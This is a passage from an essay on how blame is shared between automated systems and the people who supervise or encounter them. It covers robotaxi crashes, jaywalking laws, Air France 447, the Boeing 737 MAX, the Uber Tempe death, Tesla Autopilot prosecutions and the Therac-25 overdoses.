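Some people tested the cars. By 2018 Waymo was regularly meeting pranksters who stepped in front of its vehicles, moved away and stepped back again. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that found a trace of the same behaviour. The researchers asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small self-driving vehicle, while a passenger held a switch that could cut its power. The vehicle sometimes slowed down and sometimes kept its speed. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57 per cent of the recorded conflicts.

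The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the switch. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction, but three stops in 540 crossings is not many. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second, so the experiment is little evidence of how people behave in front of a car at normal speed.

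Soni and Fox argue that a vehicle that always yields may never get anywhere, so it should keep a small chance of not yielding. Coming uncomfortably close to people may be enough of a threat, without a collision. Even this milder threat would speed up the vehicle's journey by making people on foot more wary, though they don't benefit from the trip.

*Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews video-based field studies in which passers-by had to do "accommodation work", such as clearing a path for a robot or adapting to its movements. One of these studies, of self-driving cars in ordinary traffic, found that people could not always tell whether a stopped car was yielding to them or to someone else. Pedestrians have the upper hand that Millard-Ball describes only if they know the car will stop for them.

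An incident in San Francisco shows how much this knowledge matters. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk and that, according to her father, a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. Both may be right, but the father had no way of knowing at the time that the car would stop before reaching her.

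### Beacons for people on foot

Another proposal is for pedestrians and cyclists to carry electronic beacons, perhaps in their phones, that broadcast their position to nearby vehicles. The US Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Discussion Guide for Automated and Connected Vehicles, Pedestrians, and Bicyclists* says the main benefit is detecting people hidden from cameras by a parked car or darkness. It also says that positions are inaccurate among tall buildings, that a beacon cannot convey what its carrier intends to do, and that the signals could compromise privacy. It adds that children are less likely to have a phone, and that some adults cannot afford one or choose not to carry one.

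PBIC concludes that vehicles must detect everyone, with or without a device, because everyone has a right to travel safely on public streets. A voluntary beacon that supplements the car's sensors would be a cheap precaution, but it becomes dangerous if developers begin to rely on it. Once most cyclists carried beacons, a company could argue that an injured cyclist without one had been careless, even if better sensors would have prevented the crash.

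### The repeal of jaywalking penalties

While engineers and planners discussed stricter enforcement, several American states and cities relaxed their jaywalking laws, largely because of concern about unequal policing. A Virginia law that took effect in March 2021 barred police from stopping people for jaywalking. That year Nevada replaced its criminal penalty with a civil one, and Kansas City, Missouri, repealed a jaywalking ordinance that was more than a century old. California's Freedom to Walk Act, in force since January 2023, allows police to stop a pedestrian for an illegal crossing only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. Denver decriminalised jaywalking in 2023. In New York City, crossing mid-block or against the signal has been legal since February 2025, though pedestrians outside a crosswalk must still give way to traffic.

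These reforms changed policing much more than civil liability. California's act leaves the crossing rules in the state code and expressly preserves pedestrians' duty to take due care for their own safety. A lawyer for a driver or robotaxi company can therefore still argue that an illegal crossing was careless. The argument is less damaging than it was in Meincke's time, because California replaced contributory negligence with comparative fault in 1975. Virginia still has the older rule, so a careless pedestrian there can recover no compensation, even though the police can no longer issue a ticket.

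### How companies and officials described recent crashes

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the pedestrian "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Police told Axios that the student had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). Both the company and the police drew attention to how the girl had crossed, though neither said she was at fault.

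The braking mattered because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But Waymo's comparison places the human driver in "this same situation", so it doesn't account for whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. A car travelling at 12 miles per hour needs only half the braking distance of one at 17.

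There were reasons to slow down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that five cars were queuing at a stop sign by the school, and that the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it. The speed limit there was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the Waymo had probably been speeding moments before. That isn't in the NTSB's preliminary account, and the Waymo may have reached 17 miles per hour only after leaving the zone.

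*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the federal vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children nearby. NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles, so its investigation does not settle who would have to pay damages. If the girl sued, a court would judge her care by what is reasonable for a child of her age. Ramesh reports that the school district reinforced its pedestrian safety messages, which were sensible advice but created no legal duty.

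Other recent accounts blame a human driver. Metzger's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that a driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on a serious injury in Miami Beach in July 2026. According to that report, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo. Dallas police described a similar sequence in a death in August, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

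A robotaxi may still be partly at fault when another driver hits the pedestrian first. In San Francisco in 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. She had started to cross after the cars' light turned green. But *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the robotaxi had also accelerated as she crossed in front of it, although California law requires vehicles to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

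Courts have said less about this than companies and police have. In June 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that its warning system had failed to prevent a passenger from opening a door into her path. Her complaint gives only her side and does not show how a court would divide the fault.

### Fewer crashes, but more work for emergency crews

Robotaxis may benefit bystanders even if they also place more demands on them. Waymo reports that its cars drove 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025 and had five crashes that injured pedestrians. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 66 over the same distance in the same areas. For cyclists the figures are seven and 46. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, so the company cannot improve them by blaming the pedestrian or cyclist. By June 2026, over more than 270 million miles, Waymo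 estimated that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers would have had.

The human figures are estimates, which Waymo raises to allow for injuries not reported to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage on a broader measure, police-reportable crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile from 2021 to 2024, though more than human drivers in Austin. Some of the difference could also come from people being more careful near the cars, which crash counts cannot show. This seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from 66 pedestrian crashes to five.

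The same data also leave out most of the trouble that robotaxis cause police and fire crews. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators in August 2023 that driverless cars had interfered with her department's work 55 times that year. Stalled Waymos blocked streets in the city during a power cut in December 2025. The Verge Today (2026) reports that one blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It also reports that such delays rarely appear in the crash data that companies must send to the federal government.

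An emergency crew can sometimes move a stalled car, but it cannot prevent the next stall. The company controls the software and the size of the fleet, and it earns the fares. Under the test of control, knowledge, benefit and cost, the company should be responsible for keeping its cars out of the way, even if a firefighter is best placed to move one during an emergency.

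## Pilots and drivers who supervise automation

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone largely from accidents involving people who supervise automation, such as pilots and safety drivers, because automation had taken away much of the control that their responsibility assumed. Holding them responsible when the machine fails still seems fairer than holding a firefighter responsible for a stalled robotaxi he moves, since they agreed to look after the machine, usually for a wage, and sit at its controls.

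These accidents tend to follow the same pattern. The automation does the routine work for hours or months, and the supervisor's attention and skill decline. When conditions become too difficult for the automation, control returns to the human with little time to react. Afterwards, the law or the employer's manual treats that person as having been in charge all along.

### The limits of human monitoring

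The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because machines run it more reliably than people, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over whatever it cannot handle. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong, and both fade without practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching may have lost this skill.

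A supervisor also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. A supervisor who has to act at once must decide with very little information. Supervisors get less practice at taking over as automation becomes more reliable, so those who oversee the most reliable systems may need the most training.

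Monitoring is hard in itself. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, quotes Bainbridge's claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The claim rests on work by Norman Mackworth, who tested British servicemen in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. The men watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and pressed a key when it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which their performance barely changed.

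"Cannot" is too strong, since the men still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But someone who misses about a quarter of them is a weak safeguard, and emergencies on a road or in a cockpit are much rarer than twelve every half hour. Trust in the automation may make monitoring worse. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

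Researchers have also measured how long drivers take to respond to a transition demand, an automated vehicle's request that the human take back control within a set time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A car going 70 miles per hour travels about 280 feet in that average time. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been busy with something else.

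If a safety design allows only the average time for taking over from automation, slower drivers have a duty that they cannot perform. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency, sometimes while reading. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some had no reason to hurry, so the longest times probably overstate how slow they would be in danger. But a driver who has taken hold of the wheel may still need more time to understand the traffic ahead.

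### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automatic controls shut the reactor down and started emergency cooling, as designed. But a relief valve opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Workers had also left a valve in the emergency supply closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

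The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. An Associated Press story about the official findings began with the operators and mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. Even the presidential commission, which recommended better control rooms, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

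Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to explaining it by their actions alone. Managers had kept the reactor running while the filters clogged for weeks, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. "Human error" could also describe those decisions, or the designers' failure to show the water level, but in accident reports it generally means a mistake by the operator.

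### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Normally the computer blocks any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. If the computer loses data it needs, it switches to a mode without this protection, called Alternate Law.

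Ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft went into Alternate Law, and one of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, and the wings would stall at 10. Within 77 seconds the angle had reached 23 degrees. Recovery required pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet.

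The angle later reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set off the alarm. The pilots could not feel each other's inputs through their sticks, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

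Elish concedes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but her argument is about why they did not. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, monitoring systems more than flying by hand, and research had shown that skills decline under automation. When Airbus introduced its first fly-by-wire airliner in the 1980s, a newspaper had promised protection from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Airbus knew that the pitot tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. News reports in 2012 nevertheless led with the crew's confusion.

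Elish notes that autopilots have helped to make flying much safer. Her concern is who takes the blame for the accidents that still happen.

### The pilot in command

American aviation law assigns some of the responsibility before any accident happens. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. According to Elish, courts have consistently used this authority to decide who is liable. The rule has a sound purpose, because somebody must be able to act in an emergency without waiting for permission. The same regulation lets the pilot break other flight rules when an emergency requires it. The pilot gets authority in return for responsibility, but the wording has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying. Britain has since taken the opposite approach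 for users of authorised self-driving cars, giving them immunity for how the car drives.

Regulators add to the problem by certifying the autopilot as a piece of equipment. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that Elish cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If it disconnects with an alarm as required, and an out-of-practice pilot then misreads the instruments and crashes, the autopilot has still met its standard. No standard covers the combination of autopilot, alarms and pilot, so the pilot's mistake is the only fault under the certification system.

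This explains Flight 447 less directly than Elish suggests. The guidance she cites is for small aeroplanes, not airliners, and the American rule did not govern a French flight to Paris. Accident investigators can also look beyond certification, and the French investigators listed training and the design of the warnings among the causes. In 1974, the safety expert Jerome Lederer proposed replacing "pilot error" with narrower categories, including error induced by the aircraft's design. The certification problem therefore makes some failures easier to record than others, but an investigator or a court can correct for this bias.

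### The conviction of Air France and Airbus

A French court eventually did so. In 2019, investigating judges had dismissed the criminal case over Flight 447. Appeal judges revived it, but a trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which is less than €1,000 for every person who died.

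Both companies had blamed pilot error, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*. The list of faults that the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) published concerns what happened before the pilots made their mistakes:

- Airbus had not programmed the cockpit display to explain the cause of the failure in its first seconds, which would have helped the crew to respond correctly.
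- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts told the court that the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet.
- It had rated the loss of airspeed readings as "major" instead of "dangerous", and the higher rating would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It had been slow to warn airlines about the icing.
- Air France had not trained its crews for this failure and had made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

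The court said that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it expressly rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. Under French law, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company that contributed only indirectly to a death, while an individual must have committed a more serious fault.

Daily Sabah reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is hard to reconcile with the published list, which describes contributions to a situation that made the crash possible. The list is compatible with the pilots having made mistakes that better training and information would have prevented.

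Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law. It pointed out that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that Air France also said it would appeal, because earlier decisions had twice ruled out its criminal liability. Judges who studied the same accident for years disagreed about whether the companies' conduct was a crime. If the conviction stands, it will have come almost seventeen years after the crash and fourteen after the headlines about the crew.

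### How blame for the 737 MAX moved to Boeing

Many people at first suspected the crews when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air Flight 610 went down off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases. The following month, Congressman Sam Graves told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

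Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which Boeing had added so that the MAX would handle like older 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. If the pilots corrected the tail, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the uncommanded movement as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and start to correct it within about four seconds. The tail moved at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. In four seconds, it would move about 1.1 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees and have to pull much harder to keep the nose up.

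Evidence against this assumption came from several sources. Flight data showed that the Lion Air captain had countered MCAS more than twenty times before the crash, so he had been paying attention. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail, but without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the control column also shakes to warn of a stall, and the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes. A year later, a committee of the US House of Representatives revealed that in a 2012 simulator session, which Boeing had not told the FAA about, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

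The Lion Air crew had also never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, attribute the omission to business pressure. They write that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots. Boeing expected pilots to act as the safeguard, but they cannot fairly be blamed for failing in that role when Boeing had withheld what they needed to know.

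The crews' actions still mattered. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. They had help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit. The Ethiopian pilots, who flew after Boeing had issued a bulletin about the fault, also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report had said too little about the crew's performance.

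In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Later that year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight and agreed not to blame the pilots. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. After a further settlement, a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025.

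Flight 447's recorders lay on the seabed for two years, so early explanations of the crash were guesswork. For the MAX, investigators had recorder data from two similar crashes within five months of each other, and Congress could demand Boeing's internal documents. Without the second crash, people might have blamed the Lion Air crew for much longer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo XC90, was running Uber's own automated driving software, which was meant to do all the driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report of November 2019.

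| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds before | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle" |
| 1.5 seconds before | The software classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software identified an imminent collision, and a one-second delay on braking began |
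| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also designed it without considering pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, in effect building in the assumption behind the jaywalking ordinances of the 1920s.

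Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. After the delay, if even the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not avoid the collision, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alert. The engineers relied on the safety driver to handle the emergency. They had also set the Volvo's own automatic braking to turn off whenever their software was driving. In simulations for the NTSB, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

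The software gave Vasquez little help. Its alert came about 12 feet before impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 63 feet a second, and was about 350 feet from Herzberg when the sensors first detected her. If an alert had sounded then, a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have travelled about 170 feet before braking, and roughly another 90 while braking hard. The software could not yet have predicted that Herzberg would enter the car's path, but an early warning of an unidentified object would have left room to stop.

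Vasquez, however, spent about a third of the trip looking down, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. Police concluded that she had been streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been checking work messages. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

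The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and failure to prevent their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to a weak safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the footage.

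Prosecutors charged only one of these parties, Vasquez. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible, a remark Elish cites as an early sign of a moral crumple zone. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. A grand jury in the neighbouring county indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

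Vasquez deserves some of the blame. She had a duty to watch the road, a clear view of it and a brake pedal, and looking at a phone was an obvious breach of that duty. But Uber controlled the software, the number of people in the car and the checks on their attention, and researchers had warned for decades that a lone supervisor would stop watching. Uber could also have reduced the risk easily, as it showed after the crash when it restored the Volvo's braking, removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car and monitored drivers in real time. It was unfair to prosecute Vasquez alone and not charge Uber, which had more control over the risk.

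### The first felony case over Autopilot

Well before the Tempe crash, Google's engineers had decided that they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human, and they concentrated on cars that would not need to hand it back. Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, is driver assistance, which is automation that steers or brakes while a human must watch the road. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal, which would have formally made each one the driver's decision. Elon Musk said that year that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not yet "abdicate responsibility".

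On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S as it left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. The car ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The Associated Press believed it was the first US felony case against a driver using a widely available driver-assistance system. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

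A Tesla engineer testified that sensors indicated a hand on the steering wheel, but the car's data also showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Together, these facts show that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. Riad could have seen the red light and stopped, and he had no good reason to expect the car to do it, because Tesla did not yet offer a feature that stopped for traffic lights. The case against him was therefore stronger than the case against a driver who has seconds to correct a malfunction. But Tesla had chosen to check for a hand on the wheel instead of checking whether the driver was watching the road, and it had let the system run on roads where it could not stop for traffic lights.

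### The Katy crash

The term "moral crumple zone" applies only when the human had limited control. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, in her front room. The driver, Michael Butler, said the car had been driving itself. The public might have believed him if it had assumed that drivers in such cases are always scapegoats.

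In the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), investigators found that the driver, Butler, had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was going faster than 70 miles per hour in a 30-mile-per-hour zone. Court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) allege that the speed rose to 73 within about six seconds, that Butler neither braked nor tried to steer away, and that the car had no mechanical faults. Investigators also found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD too timid" and similar phrases.

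Pressing the accelerator is different from failing to notice something. If Butler deliberately pressed it, he had taken over the car's speed and was driving, with full control and a clear view of the risk. In that case, no machine failure shifted blame onto him.

Some doubt remains about whether Butler pressed the pedal deliberately. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he told police he had changed the music on the touch screen and then passed out. The pedal data record how far the pedal went down, but not whether he was conscious. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs, which weakens his account but does not rule out a simple faint. This matters because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and an unconscious person cannot be reckless. His phone searches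 suggest a motive for speeding up, but they don't show what he was doing in those six seconds.

The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* treated the finding as clearing the software in this crash, but the NTSB had said that it had yet to determine the probable cause and that all aspects remained under investigation. Fortune (2026) wrote more cautiously that the pedal data suggested the software was not to blame.

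*Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's daughter and son-in-law have sued both Butler and Tesla. Their claim against Tesla could succeed even if Butler pressed the accelerator. They could argue that a car able to recognise a house should not accelerate into it at full power, whoever is pressing the pedal. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury put part of the fault on Tesla even though the driver had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator. But a claim that the car lacked a safeguard against a driver's mistake would be much weaker than one based on Butler's original story that the car drove itself into the house.

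### Who holds the data

Investigators usually need several kinds of record to divide blame between a supervisor and a machine. Pedal, brake and steering data show what the human did. The automation's log shows whether it was on, what it detected and when it issued a warning. Video shows where the driver was looking, and medical or phone records may explain why. In Tempe, the software log revealed the one-second delay and the cabin video revealed Vasquez's inattention. With only one of these records, investigators could have put nearly all the blame on either the software or Vasquez.

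Most modern cars have an event data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. American rules have required it to store about five seconds of speed, brake and accelerator data before a crash, which would have covered most of the acceleration in Katy. The rules do not require it to record what driver-assistance software detected or decided. That information is in the manufacturer's logs, which Tesla's cars can send to the company wirelessly.

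Tesla could therefore give its account of the Katy crash before investigators did. Within days, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way and kept it down even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB published similar findings on 15 July, more than three weeks later, according to Covering Katy. Tesla was right about the pedal, but until then Butler had only his memory to set against a log that the company had read and chosen to quote, and the public could not check what else the log contained.

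Independent data can also protect a manufacturer from a false accusation. After a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local police said they were almost certain nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB had the car's fire-damaged recorder repaired. The Verge Today (2021) reported that the recorder's data showed both front seats occupied, both belts buckled and the accelerator pressed as far as 98.8 per cent.

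Manufacturers have less control over crash evidence in aviation than in driving. After an air crash, a government investigator takes charge of the flight recorders, and the manufacturer helps interpret the data under the investigator's rules. The NTSB uses a similar arrangement for the car crashes it investigates, and Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash before investigators had assessed it. But the NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes. In the rest, a driver who wants to show that the automation failed will often have to get the proof from the company that built it.

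## Doctors who act on a machine's output

In 1986 Fritz Hager, a hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, got this kind of proof himself. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, had burned two of the hospital's patients, both of whom died. After the first accident the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. After the second, Hager worked with the machine's operator until they could make it deliver an overdose on demand.

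*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Most of the blame fell on AECL, the machine's manufacturer, and little on the technicians who operated it. Doctors who use software today may receive more of the blame, because their job is to judge the software's advice before acting on it.

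### Why the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, with a target and filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The previous model had independent hardware that kept the beam off if something was wrong, but in the Therac-25 its manufacturer, AECL, left much of this protection to software written by one programmer.

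The Tyler operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made in that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Simulations suggested that the first Tyler patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180.

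Elish presents these accidents as a case in which no moral crumple zone formed, and gives three reasons. The overdoses came to light slowly, so inquiries had already found the maker at fault before the press noticed. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. The machine had also clearly failed to work as its designers intended, whereas the autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected as designed.

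Leveson and Turner's account supports these reasons only in part. Discovery was slow, though perhaps not as slow as Elish suggests. She writes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose in June 1985, but the newspaper story she quotes appeared in 1986. AECL caused much of the delay. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn, the company sent back two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible. The hospital's staff had already X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks on her skin. The delay may have protected technicians from blame, but it left later patients exposed to the machine.

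Operators could also see that the machine was malfunctioning. In Tyler, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units when the operator had asked for 202. She pressed "P", for "proceed", and the machine fired again. This looks like ignoring a warning only out of context, because the manual did not explain the code, her training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. She could tell that the machine had stopped but not that it had overdosed the patient.

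The defect became clear only because Hager and the operator reproduced it. AECL's engineers had spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and found nothing, and they had blamed an earlier overdose in Ontario on a faulty switch. Leveson and Turner warn against naming a single cause. During the first Tyler accident, the hospital's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient. A woman injured in Marietta, Georgia, sued both the hospital and AECL, and the case settled out of court.

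Hager's demonstration that fast, practised typing could cause an overdose probably did most to protect the technicians. A doctor who follows bad advice from modern software will seldom have similar evidence. The software may have worked as designed, since its maker expects it to be wrong some of the time, and the doctor chose to act on the recommendation.

### The learned intermediary

American courts use the learned intermediary doctrine to decide whom the maker of a drug or medical device must warn. A federal appeals court introduced the phrase in 1966, in a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's sight.

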